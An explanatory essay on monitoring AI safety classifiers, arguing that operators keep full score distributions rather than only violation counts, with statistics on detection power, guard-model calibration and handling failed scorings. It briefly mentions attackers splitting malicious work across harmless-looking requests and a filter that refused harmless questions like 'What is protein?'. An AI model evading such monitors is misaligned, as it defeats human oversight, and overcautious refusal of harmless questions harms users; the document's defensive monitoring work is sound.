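# Monitoring the full distribution of safety-classifier scores on AI outputs

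## Safety classifiers, scores and violation counts

A safety classifier is a model that takes a prompt, an AI system's output, or both, and returns a score for how likely the material is to be harmful in a specified way. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these classifiers to catch, for example, instructions for making a weapon or sexual images of children. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models that need little compute, describes separate classifiers on inputs and outputs as already standard for frontier models, the most capable models available.

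A large service produces far more scores than anyone can read, so operators usually count how many crossed a cut-off. The count is easy to chart and explain. Operators can instead keep all the scores and track how their distribution changes from week to week. The value of this extra work depends on what a score is and why the operator chose that cut-off.

### What a classifier reads and returns

The simplest kind of safety classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless material. Developers can use one such classifier, the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API, for free. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. A developer can act on the flags alone, or ignore them and choose a score cut-off for each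 category.

A guard language model does a similar job by answering in words. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one from the chip maker Nvidia. The model's prompt template contains a user's request, the assistant's reply if there is one, and either a list of harm categories or a policy written by the operator. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" for the request and again for the reply. These answers contain no number, so an operator who wants a score has to derive one, for example from the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe".

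OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also works from a written policy, which OpenAI says developers can revise easily because the model takes the policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate. Revising the policy also complicates monitoring, because scores from before and after the change no longer measure quite the same thing.

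Anthropic has its Claude models rate their own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each response, the system appends a short instruction, roughly to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether it refused, and gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory, so it only needs to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. Self-assessment has run on a large portion of Claude's traffic since June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

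Scores on prompts describe what people ask for, while scores on replies describe what the system produced. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a classifier that reads only the prompt gives the same label whichever model answers. Such a classifier therefore has to reject every prompt that could draw harmful output from any model. The main flag in Anthropic's self-assessment concerns the request, and refusal is a separate entry, so the flagged conversations may include many in which Claude declined and produced nothing harmful.

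Monitors also differ in how much context they receive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes one monitor that receives a single assistant message and others that receive the whole transcript so far. The longer context is useful because attackers can spread a malicious operation over many requests that each look harmless alone, as Abdullahi notes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. But a score per message and a score per conversation are different quantities, so if an operator switches from one to the other, the scores from before and after the switch are not comparable.

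### The vocabulary of scores

A *score* is the number a safety classifier returns, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher number usually meaning more likely harmful. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of spoken dialogue, reverses this direction, using a judge prompt that asks for a number from 0.0 to 1.0 where lower means more unsafe. Unless someone has calibrated the classifier, that is, checked its scores against human labels, a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such outputs are harmful. This is true even when the scores add up to 1 across the possible classes, as they do in Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a commercial detector of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

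The *threshold* is the score above which an operator blocks, flags or counts an output. The *violation count* is the number of outputs in a period whose score is above the threshold, and the *violation rate* is that count divided by the total number of outputs in the period.

The *score distribution* is how the scores of all outputs in a period are spread over the scale. The *cumulative distribution*, F(s), describes it by giving the share of outputs that scored s or less. A *quantile* does the reverse and gives the score for a chosen share. For example, the 0.9 quantile is the lowest score s for which at least 90% of outputs scored s or less.

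Suppose ten outputs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.8 the violation count is 1 and the violation rate is 10%. Seven of the ten scored 0.10 or less, so F(0.10) = 0.7. The 0.5 quantile (the median) is 0.05, and the 0.9 quantile is 0.55. The violation rate turns out to be a single reading of the cumulative distribution:

violation rate = 1 − F(threshold)

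Anyone with the distribution can therefore calculate the count at any threshold, but the count isn't enough to reconstruct the distribution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, warns of a similar loss of information in its own yes-or-no labels, which can miss a reply that is still acceptable but more self-serving than before.

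*Drift* is a lasting change in the score distribution, whatever its cause. Scores can drift because the AI system has started to produce worse material, because new users ask different questions, or because someone has retrained the classifier. To identify drift, an operator needs a *reference period*, which is an earlier period or a fixed set of scores to compare later scores against. The operator ultimately wants to know the *prevalence*, the true share of outputs that are harmful under a stated policy, but no classifier returns this number.

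### Blocking, reviewing and measuring

Operators use scores to block individual outputs, choose cases for human review, and measure a whole population of outputs. A threshold that suits one use can be a poor choice for another.

Classifiers that block content run while the user waits. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, text classifiers check a request before the system generates anything, image classifiers check any pictures the user supplies, and a last step analyses the finished image before the user sees it. For text streamed word by word, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* proposes a small classifier that scores the answer so far at a few checkpoints and stops the stream if a score raises an alarm, though the user may already have read some of the harmful text. A high score doesn't have to end the exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for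 Claude* describes several classifiers that run at once, each checking for a different kind of harm, and their results can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude's response.

A stricter blocking threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but refuses more harmless ones. Developers who worry more about letting harmful requests through will accept many mistaken refusals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when asking "What is protein?" moved the user to a less capable model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anyone charting the filter's interventions that week would have needed to know that its treatment of harmless questions was changing.

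Choosing cases for review means ranking them. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* mentions Google's Content Safety API, which assigns each image or video a review priority that rises with the likelihood of abuse. Because reviewers' time is limited, a sensible threshold for a team that can read 500 cases a day is one that yields about that many. If the operator keeps adjusting the threshold to fit the team, the violation count will stay steady even when the prevalence of violations changes, and it will jump when the company hires more reviewers.

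Measuring a population is a different task. The operator wants to know how much harmful material the system produces and whether that amount is changing, so no single output matters much. A count of blocked outputs can't measure this in a case like the one in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, because a filter that is off blocks nothing. Suppose an operator in that position later runs a classifier over the stored chats, and it flags 1,000 transcripts as high risk. Human readers can review those transcripts, but estimating how much dangerous material the chats held also requires knowing how many of the 1,000 were false alarms and how many dangerous transcripts the classifier missed.

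Any company can be tempted to measure harm by counting blocked or flagged outputs, because blocking filters and review queues already log them and the logs are easy to total. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers offline monitoring and blocking classifiers under separate headings. This is sensible, but a company can separate the systems and still measure harm with whichever count is available. Companies choose the threshold behind that count based on how bad a wrong refusal is or how large the review team is, rather than to estimate prevalence.

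### What developers publish

Anthropic's published figures on self-assessment show how much finding harmful conversations can differ from measuring how common they are. Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the 78% doesn't account for harm that both models miss. Self-assessment still looks good for finding cases, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

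Suppose an operator used the same setting to measure harm across a million conversations. Assume, purely for the arithmetic, that the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of them and that the 1% false-positive rate applies to all the rest. Self-assessment then flags 780 of the 1,000 and another 9,990 of the remaining 999,000, for a total of 10,770. Only about 7% of these are conversations that the stronger classifier would also flag. If the number of conversations the stronger classifier would flag doubles to 2,000, the total rises to 11,540, an increase of about 7%. If that number stays at 1,000 but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the total rises to 11,769. A slight change in how the classifier treats harmless conversations therefore raises the count more than a doubling of misuse does. Reviewers can manage the false positives by starting with the highest priority scores,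 but there is no similar remedy for a violation count.

OpenAI has published a different kind of figure, performance data for a child-safety classifier, which is rare in this field. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that basic transparency about such classifiers was "entirely absent". A model card is a short document that sets out a model's intended use, performance and limitations. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published one for its new CSAM image classifier, which scores images so that moderators can decide which to review first. Three of the people who made the April complaint also signed *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which welcomes the card and argues that such performance data helps organisations decide where to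 set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

The card distinguishes offline evaluation, on a prepared test set, from online evaluation, and has a section on understanding online precision. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. It depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. With the same threshold and error rates, precision will be far lower on live traffic, where abusive images are rare, than on a test set in which half the images are abusive. In production, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as novel CSAM, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

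Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI's early internal evaluations suggested the new classifier would send 48% fewer images to review than the existing system while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with this reduction (1 divided by 0.52 is 1.92). The change helps reviewers, but a platform that switched classifiers and kept counting flags as violations would see its count fall by nearly half with no change in the amount of abusive material.

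The violation count can also change while the classifier stays the same. Rodriguez and colleagues point to the card's results by race, in which the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. They are rightly concerned about the children whom the system protects less well. Because of this gap, if images of Black children became a larger share of the abusive material on a platform, the classifier would catch a smaller share of the total, and the violation count could fall even if abuse held steady or grew.

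All these published figures describe a classifier's performance in a particular evaluation. None of them is a score distribution, let alone one tracked over time. Some developers may still publish one, and companies may well keep one in-house. Business customers of Anthropic's new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta since 23 November, receive reports with information such as harm categories, case status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi. Those details help with handling cases rather than tracking score distributions. The need for continuous monitoring is already recognized. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the overall effectiveness of its safeguards may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and an evaluation from one month cannot detect a shift in the next. Outside developers can start keeping scores now, because OpenAI's Moderation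 API already gives its users a score in every category for each item.

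## What a violation count leaves out

Suppose an operator scores every chatbot output and counts those above 0.9. The table shows the share of outputs in each score range for a reference period and for the current period.

| Score | Reference period | Current period | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 90.0% | 86.0% | −4% |
| 0.1–0.3 | 6.0% | 8.0% | +33% |
| 0.3–0.6 | 2.5% | 3.7% | +48% |
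| 0.6–0.9 | 1.3% | 2.1% | +62% |
| 0.9–1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

If the chatbot produced a million outputs in each period, the violation count is 2,000 both times. But the number of outputs that scored between 0.6 and 0.9 rose from 13,000 to 21,000. With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the violation rate would have risen from 1.5% to 2.3%.

The distribution of scores below the threshold has clearly changed, but an operator who kept only the violation count would have no reason to investigate. Whether the chatbot is producing more harmful material depends on how many outputs in each band human reviewers would call harmful, which these figures don't show.

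Medical researchers lose information in the same way when they sort patients into "high" and "low" groups. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that this makes people just either side of the cut-off look very different when their measurements are nearly the same. In the chatbot's case, an output that scored 0.89 isn't counted, while one that scored 0.91 counts as much as any other violation. There is probably no real boundary between the two, particularly if the operator chose the threshold to suit the size of a review team.

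The count also ignores how far above the threshold the outputs score. A reader's comment on the statistics blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors treat a blood level of the enzyme lipase above 300 as a sign of acute pancreatitis. Patients above that level are, as a group, much more likely to have the disease, but a level of 301 is very little evidence by itself, while 3,000 is much stronger. Similarly, the scores of the chatbot's 2,000 violations could rise from near 0.91 to near 0.99 without changing the count. The operator would need a statistic on the highest scores to notice.

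The top band in the table did not change. Often, though, a change that raises middling scores also pushes some outputs over the threshold, which raises the violation count. The problem then is how much data an operator needs to distinguish that rise from ordinary variation.

### The statistical cost of a threshold

In statistics, dichotomising means replacing a numerical measurement with a yes or a no. Statisticians can calculate how much information this loses, at least for a simple kind of change.

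Raw scores between 0 and 1 usually don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), even roughly, because most outputs score close to 0. A transformation such as the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), spreads them out. We assume that the transformed scores are roughly normal, measure them in standard deviations from the reference mean, and then raise every score by a small amount δ.

The mean of n scores rises by δ, and its sampling variance is 1/n. The squared change divided by the variance indicates how clearly the change stands out from chance. For the mean, this ratio is nδ².

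Now take the violation rate p at a threshold t. When every score rises by δ, the outputs that newly cross the threshold are those that were less than δ below it. Their share is about φ(t)δ, where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. The sampling variance of the violation rate is p(1 − p)/n, so the square of the change divided by the variance is nφ(t)²δ²/[p(1 − p)]. Dividing this by the figure for the mean gives:

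efficiency of the count relative to the mean = φ(t)² / [p(1 − p)]

The sample size and δ cancel out of this ratio, which is an instance of Pitman's asymptotic relative efficiency, a standard way to compare two tests when samples are large and the change is small. *Adjusting for non-confounding covariates in case-control association studies* (2022) restates the formal definition, which divides each test statistic's standard deviation (scaled for sample size) by the rate at which the statistic responds to the change. The relative efficiency is the square of the ratio between the two results.

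With the threshold at the median, the violation count is 64% as efficient as the mean score, so the mean of 64 outputs is as informative about the shift as the count from 100. The count's efficiency falls to 13% with the threshold at two standard deviations, where about 2.3% of outputs are violations, and to 1.5% at three standard deviations, where about 0.135% are.

Psychologists and medical statisticians have long known the figure for the median. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues give the factor by which splitting a normal variable weakens its correlation with another variable. The square of that factor is the efficiency above. In their worked example, 50 observations showed a statistically significant correlation of 0.30. After a median split, the correlation was 0.21 and no longer significant. They calculate that the split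 reduced statistical power as much as discarding 18 of the 50 observations would. Altman and Royston similarly equate a median split with discarding a third of the data.

A violation threshold is almost never at the median, though, and the loss grows as the threshold moves towards either end of the scale. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) finds the same pattern in a model for mapping disease, where the loss was largest when the share of people above the cut-off was close to 0% or 100%. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) shows that as a weather event such as an extreme wind becomes rarer, a record of whether it happened carries less information about its probability, while a model of the full range of values can still use data from every ordinary day. That analysis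 assumes the full model is correct. An operator who uses the bulk of the scores to draw conclusions about the highest scores relies on a similar assumption, that the highest scores move with the rest, which did not hold in the table at the start.

People tend to underestimate these losses in practice. Erik describes a study he did with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials, about two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no trials were larger on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, but they still had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The people who ran them had apparently enlarged their samples to make up for the less informative outcome, but not by enough. Some outcomes may have been yes-or-no by nature, so dichotomising may not explain the whole gap.

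An operator can avoid most of the loss without keeping every score. Altman and Royston note that with four or five groups the loss can be quite small, although this depends on where the groups begin and end. For a small shift of all scores, the efficiency of a set of bins is the sum over the bins of [φ(a) − φ(b)]² divided by the bin's share of outputs, where a and b are the bin's edges in standard deviations. Five bins with equal shares of the outputs have an efficiency of about 90%. The five bins in the table, which put 90% of the outputs into one bin, have an efficiency of about 36%, and the violation count from the same table has an efficiency of 2%.

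### How many outputs an operator needs

Percentages like these are easier to judge when converted to sample sizes. Suppose the operator compares two periods of equal size with a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

Suppose first that all scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations. To detect this from the mean, the operator needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 1,570 outputs per period. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% test and the 80% power.

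With a threshold at three standard deviations, the same shift raises the violation rate from 0.135% to 0.187%. That is an increase of nearly 40%, but a sample of 1,570 outputs contains only two or three violations in either period. If p₀ and p₁ are the violation rates before and after the change, the number of outputs per period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 95,000 outputs, with around 128 violations in the first period and 177 in the second. The efficiency of 1.5% would suggest about 108,000 outputs. That figure is higher because the efficiency formula treats the normal curve as flat near the threshold. The curve rises towards the middle, so an upward shift moves slightly more outputs over the threshold than the formula predicts.

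Now suppose that 0.05% of outputs jump to a score four standard deviations above the mean and the rest stay where they were. This might happen if a few users discover a way around the chatbot's training. The violation rate rises from 0.135% to about 0.185%, almost the same increase as before, so the operator needs about 100,000 outputs per period to detect the change from the count. But the mean rises by only 0.0005 × 4 = 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 3.9 million outputs per period.

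| Change | Outputs per period to detect it from the mean | Outputs per period to detect it from the count |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,570 | about 95,000 |
| 0.05% of outputs jump to four standard deviations | about 3.9 million | about 100,000 |

The mean is better for detecting a small change that affects most outputs, such as a new version of the chatbot that gives slightly riskier answers, and the count is better for detecting a severe change that affects very few. An operator who watches only the count will be slow to notice a gradual, general change, but the count is still worth keeping, because someone watching only the mean could miss a serious failure for a long time.

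These differences may hardly matter for the largest services, since a chatbot with ten million outputs a day produces 95,000 in about 14 minutes. They matter much more when an operator monitors one customer, one language or one rare category of harm. At 2,000 outputs a day, the operator could detect the general shift from the mean within a day, but would need about seven weeks to detect it from the count. Detecting the isolated jumps would take about seven weeks from the count and more than five years from the mean.

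All these figures depend on the normal curve, especially those at three standard deviations, where a real distribution of safety scores may look quite different. MacCallum and colleagues report that departures from normality usually change the effect of dichotomising only slightly unless they are extreme, but safety scores may well be an extreme case. A large mass of harmless outputs and a small cluster of harmful ones won't necessarily form a single bell curve on any scale. An operator with stored scores can check the figures by adding a small artificial shift to a sample of the scores and measuring how much data is needed to detect it.

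In another simulation, MacCallum and colleagues drew samples of 50 from a population with a true correlation of 0.10. Splitting one variable at the median made the correlation look stronger in 4,126 of 10,000 samples, just by chance. Chance will also sometimes make a violation count change more sharply than the mean when scores shift generally, so a few charts aren't enough to judge which measure is better at detecting such a shift.

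Some changes in a distribution also barely affect its mean. A reader of Erik's post gave the example of two groups with means of 0.001 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. A researcher would need 443 people per group to detect a difference by counting those below −0.5 (31% against 40%), but about 39 million to detect one by comparing the means. Erik had already pointed out that there are dedicated tests for a change in variance. An operator can use one of these, or a measure of the distance between two whole distributions, only if they have kept the individual scores.

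Keeping the scores lets the operator calculate a violation count at every possible threshold, which creates a temptation to choose the threshold after seeing the results. In the opening example, about 4,100 outputs per period would be enough to detect the growth of the 0.6–0.9 band, but only if the operator decided in advance to watch that band. Altman and Royston warn that researchers who try several cut-offs and report the one with the most convincing result run a high risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and will exaggerate the size of any real effect. The operator should therefore fix the thresholds before looking at the new period.

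### Outputs that come in groups

The sample sizes above are correct only if outputs are independent, but outputs from the same conversation tend to have similar scores. Survey statisticians allow for this kind of similarity by multiplying the required sample by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of outputs in each conversation, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two outputs from the same conversation.

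For the mean, ρ is the correlation between scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) explains that for the count, ρ is the correlation between whether outputs cross the threshold, which can be very different. Suppose each conversation contains 20 outputs and the scores are normal with a correlation of 0.2. The operator then needs 4.8 times as many outputs to detect the general shift from the mean, or about 7,500. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the correlation for the count is only about 0.007, so the number of outputs needed rises by about 14%, to roughly 108,000. The mean still requires fewer outputs, but by a factor of 14 instead of 60.

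Noonan found a similar pattern in real data. In a collection of documents, 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating a cut-off at the median, and about 621 for estimating a cut-off at the 95th percentile.

Conversely, extreme scores can be grouped even when scores overall are not. Noonan also looked at a question-answering model's scores for how likely a question was to have no answer, grouping the questions by the paragraph they referred to. Within a paragraph, the scores had almost no correlation (−0.003), but whether a score was in the top 10% was correlated (0.064). Safety scores could easily behave like this. If one persistent user produces most of a week's severe outputs, the violations are heavily grouped even though ordinary scores are not. The 100,000 outputs in the example of isolated jumps would then be too few.

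### The case for counts

In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization* (2009), DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci collected reasons for dichotomising, or turning a numerical measure into a yes-or-no one, from 66 researchers who had published work with dichotomised variables and 53 authors from a journal of psychological methods. They tested many of these reasons in simulations. The original numerical measure was better in most circumstances and never much worse, though in some specific situations the yes-or-no version did as well or better. For an operator, the isolated jumps are an important exception to "never much worse", because there the mean requires 39 times as much data as the count.

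The count may also do better when much of the variation in scores is noise. MacCallum and colleagues accept that a researcher could justify dichotomising scores by showing that the discarded information is essentially error. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) gives an example. The Alda score measures, from 0 to 10, how well a patient with bipolar disorder has responded to lithium, and researchers usually call anyone with 7 or more a responder.

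Fifty-nine raters at 18 sites scored the same 12 written cases. Site averages ranged from 7.2 to 9.1 for a case with an agreed score of 9, and from 1 to 7.5 for a case with an agreed score of 5. Nunes and colleagues modeled the ratings and found that the yes-or-no version retained more information about the agreed scores than the full scale when they added enough noise, but the full scale retained more when there was less noise.

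Safety scores could have the same weakness. A classifier might reliably recognise instructions for making a weapon, but the difference between a score of 0.02 and a score of 0.05 might depend mostly on the length or style of a harmless answer. A large, easily detected shift in the mean could then be irrelevant to safety. The operator can test this by having people label a sample of low-scoring outputs and checking whether harm is more common at 0.05 than at 0.02. This may take a lot of labels, since harm is rare at both scores.

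Another argument for counts is that they correspond to something the system did. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier labels each output safe or unsafe and the application passes or blocks it accordingly. If the violation threshold is also the blocking threshold, a count of 2,000 means that the application blocked 2,000 outputs. A manager can use that figure to plan for complaints or appeals without assuming a normal distribution. The manager can't read the number of blocked outputs directly from a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean score.

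A single threshold can also work well for deciding when to interrupt a language model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for doing this in real time and finds that calibrating one threshold on a suitable signal is simple and effective, with negligible extra computation. This is good evidence for using a threshold to stop unsafe outputs, but not for using the number of stops to measure a whole population of outputs.

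The cancer research guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions, but stresses that categories are unnecessary for statistical analysis. A commenter on Erik's post compares this to an athletics coach, who has to decide whether a runner makes the team but doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that shows only "fast" or "slow". An operator can likewise block outputs at a score of 0.9 and still analyse all the scores.

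Counts are also easy to explain, which matters when the audience includes managers, regulators and the public. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of how accurate people want AI tools to be, reports a two-way split of the answers alongside an analysis of the full five-point scale. It warns that using only such a split often requires 1.5 to 2 times as many respondents. For a small general shift and a safety threshold at three standard deviations, a violation count requires nearly 70 times as many outputs as the full scores do, so it is a much poorer substitute for the full scale than a split in a typical survey. A report can still lead with the count if it also includes the distribution for readers who want more detail.

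A count also makes an alarm easier to investigate. If the number of violations jumps from 2,000 to 3,000, reviewers can start by reading the violations. An alarm based on the whole distribution shows little more than that the scores have changed. Leong (2026) says that the tests in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, which mostly compared harmful prompts with a harmless reference set, measure the detection of a deliberately constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. When every score has risen by a tenth of a standard deviation, no particular output is responsible, so the operator has to work out the cause from the stored scores and whatever information accompanies them.

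## From classifier outputs to a stored distribution

Before an operator can compare score distributions, software must get a number from the classifier for each output and store it in a usable form. This involves several choices, and changing one later can shift the stored distribution even if the chatbot stays the same.

### How a verdict becomes a score

A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" calculates probabilities before it produces either word. It gives every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two answer words, ignore all other tokens, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to 1. If z is the logit of each word:

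score = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)]

For example, if the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 3% and "safe" a probability of 90%, the score is 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032. The score excludes the remaining 7%, which went to other tokens.

The same formula works for guard models that answer "yes" or "no", but an answer can have several spellings. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of guard models from IBM, adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes" and of "No". An operator who switches from counting one spelling of each answer to counting all of them will get slightly different scores from the same model.

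Some companies' interfaces return only the most probable tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied how assigned roles affect a model's moral judgements, used OpenAI interfaces that listed only the top 20. When a possible answer was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the lowest probability on the list. Applied to a guard model, this rule would set an artificial minimum for the scores of harmless outputs. If "unsafe" is missing and the 20th token has a probability of 0.00001, the score would be about 0.00001 even if the true value is a thousand times smaller.

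Other interfaces hide the probabilities altogether. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of content moderators, could record only a verdict and a self-reported confidence from 1 to 10 for one of OpenAI's reasoning models. A score built from those two answers can take at most 11 values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), so its distribution has very little detail.

### Why scores pile up near 0 and 1

Guard models usually give very confident answers. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets. On one set of prompts, most answers from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100% (a score below 0.1 or above 0.9). This confidence was often misplaced. Even the best model for classifying prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

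Newer guard models have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed test prompts to several models a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. They attribute this to the usual training method, which teaches a model to predict a single verdict word and so encourages it to rely on a few telling phrases.

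The formula also contributes to the piling up. The log-odds of the score are simply the difference between the two logits:

ln[s/(1 − s)] = z(unsafe) − z(safe)

| Score | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −9.2 | −6.9 | −4.6 | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

A difference of 7 between the logits gives a score above 0.999, so any larger difference barely changes the score. If a new version of a chatbot moves a typical harmless answer from 0.0001 to 0.001, the score rises by only 0.0009, too little to notice on an ordinary chart. The log-odds rise by 2.3, about as much as in a move from 0.9 to 0.99. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, the mean raw score is roughly the share of confident "unsafe" verdicts, so it can miss the same changes that a violation count misses.

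It is best to store the log-odds themselves, because rounding scores can erase the differences between the highest ones. If software rounds scores to two decimal places, 0.996 and 0.99999 both become 1, and a score of exactly 1 has no finite log-odds. This can happen even without deliberate rounding, because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, can't represent any value between about 0.996 and 1.

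A classifier's developer may also rescale the scores to correct overconfidence. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant. Hu found that the best constant for six general-purpose language models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and that the correction made their confidence much more accurate without changing the order of the scores. However, rescaling changes which outputs exceed a fixed threshold. With a constant of 3, an old score of 0.9 becomes 0.675. An operator who keeps counting scores above 0.9 will count only outputs that previously scored above about 0.999.

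### Different classifiers, different shapes

Leong recorded the scores that each of four classifiers gave to 500 harmless prompts. Two were encoders, relatively small models that take in a text and return a score directly. Their scores clustered near zero, with standard deviations of 0.087 for a version of DeBERTa and 0.066 for Text-Moderation. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models that generate text. Their scores were more spread out, with standard deviations of 0.144 and 0.141, and more of them were far from zero.

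The encoders may have had an advantage, because Leong had fine-tuned both on WildGuardMix, the dataset that also supplied the harmless prompts for the study's control tests. Part of the difference may therefore come from training on similar data rather than from the type of model.

The wider spread is consistent with the finding that guard models are overconfident. If a classifier scored 98% of harmless prompts at 0 and the other 2% at 0.95, the standard deviation would be 0.13, close to the figures for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. A classifier that gave many prompts mildly uncertain scores could have the same standard deviation. An operator who stores only a mean and a standard deviation can't distinguish these cases, even though a few confident mistakes call for a different response than many mildly uncertain scores.

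### When there is no score

A classifier sometimes returns no usable score. Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to each rate the risk of 100 prompts, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. None returned a valid score. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and this text used up all 16 tokens, so the replies were empty. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models returned valid scores for 100, 100 and 99 of the prompts.

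In an earlier test, Leong's software had recorded a default score of 1.0 whenever a reply was empty, and 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt, harmless or not, as extremely dangerous. Leong first suspected a side effect of how the companies had trained the models, and only later traced most of the pattern to the token limit.

Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of a million outputs in a period that would normally have 2,000 violations. If the software records each failure as 1.0, the violation count jumps to about 12,000 and somebody will investigate. If it records 0 instead, the count falls slightly to about 1,980, and 10,000 unexamined outputs are recorded as perfectly safe.

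The operator should therefore count failed scorings separately and leave them out of the score distribution. The count also gives a range for the violation rate. In this example, the rate could be anywhere from 0.198%, if none of the failed outputs would have scored above the threshold, to 1.198%, if all of them would have. Failures can be much rarer with a well-designed prompt. Hu's software failed to read only 2 of 8,388 replies.

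Failures to return a score may not happen at random. o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens for half of its replies to simple harmless prompts to contain a score, but about 117 for harmful prompts. The harmful prompts also had extra text appended, so their harmfulness may not be the reason. Whatever the cause, the missing scores in this test came disproportionately from harmful prompts, which mattered most. Even with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts.

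A number in the reply isn't always a valid score either. Leong found stored scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale that ended at 1. The software should reject such values, because reducing them to 1 would record an error in reading the reply as a violation.

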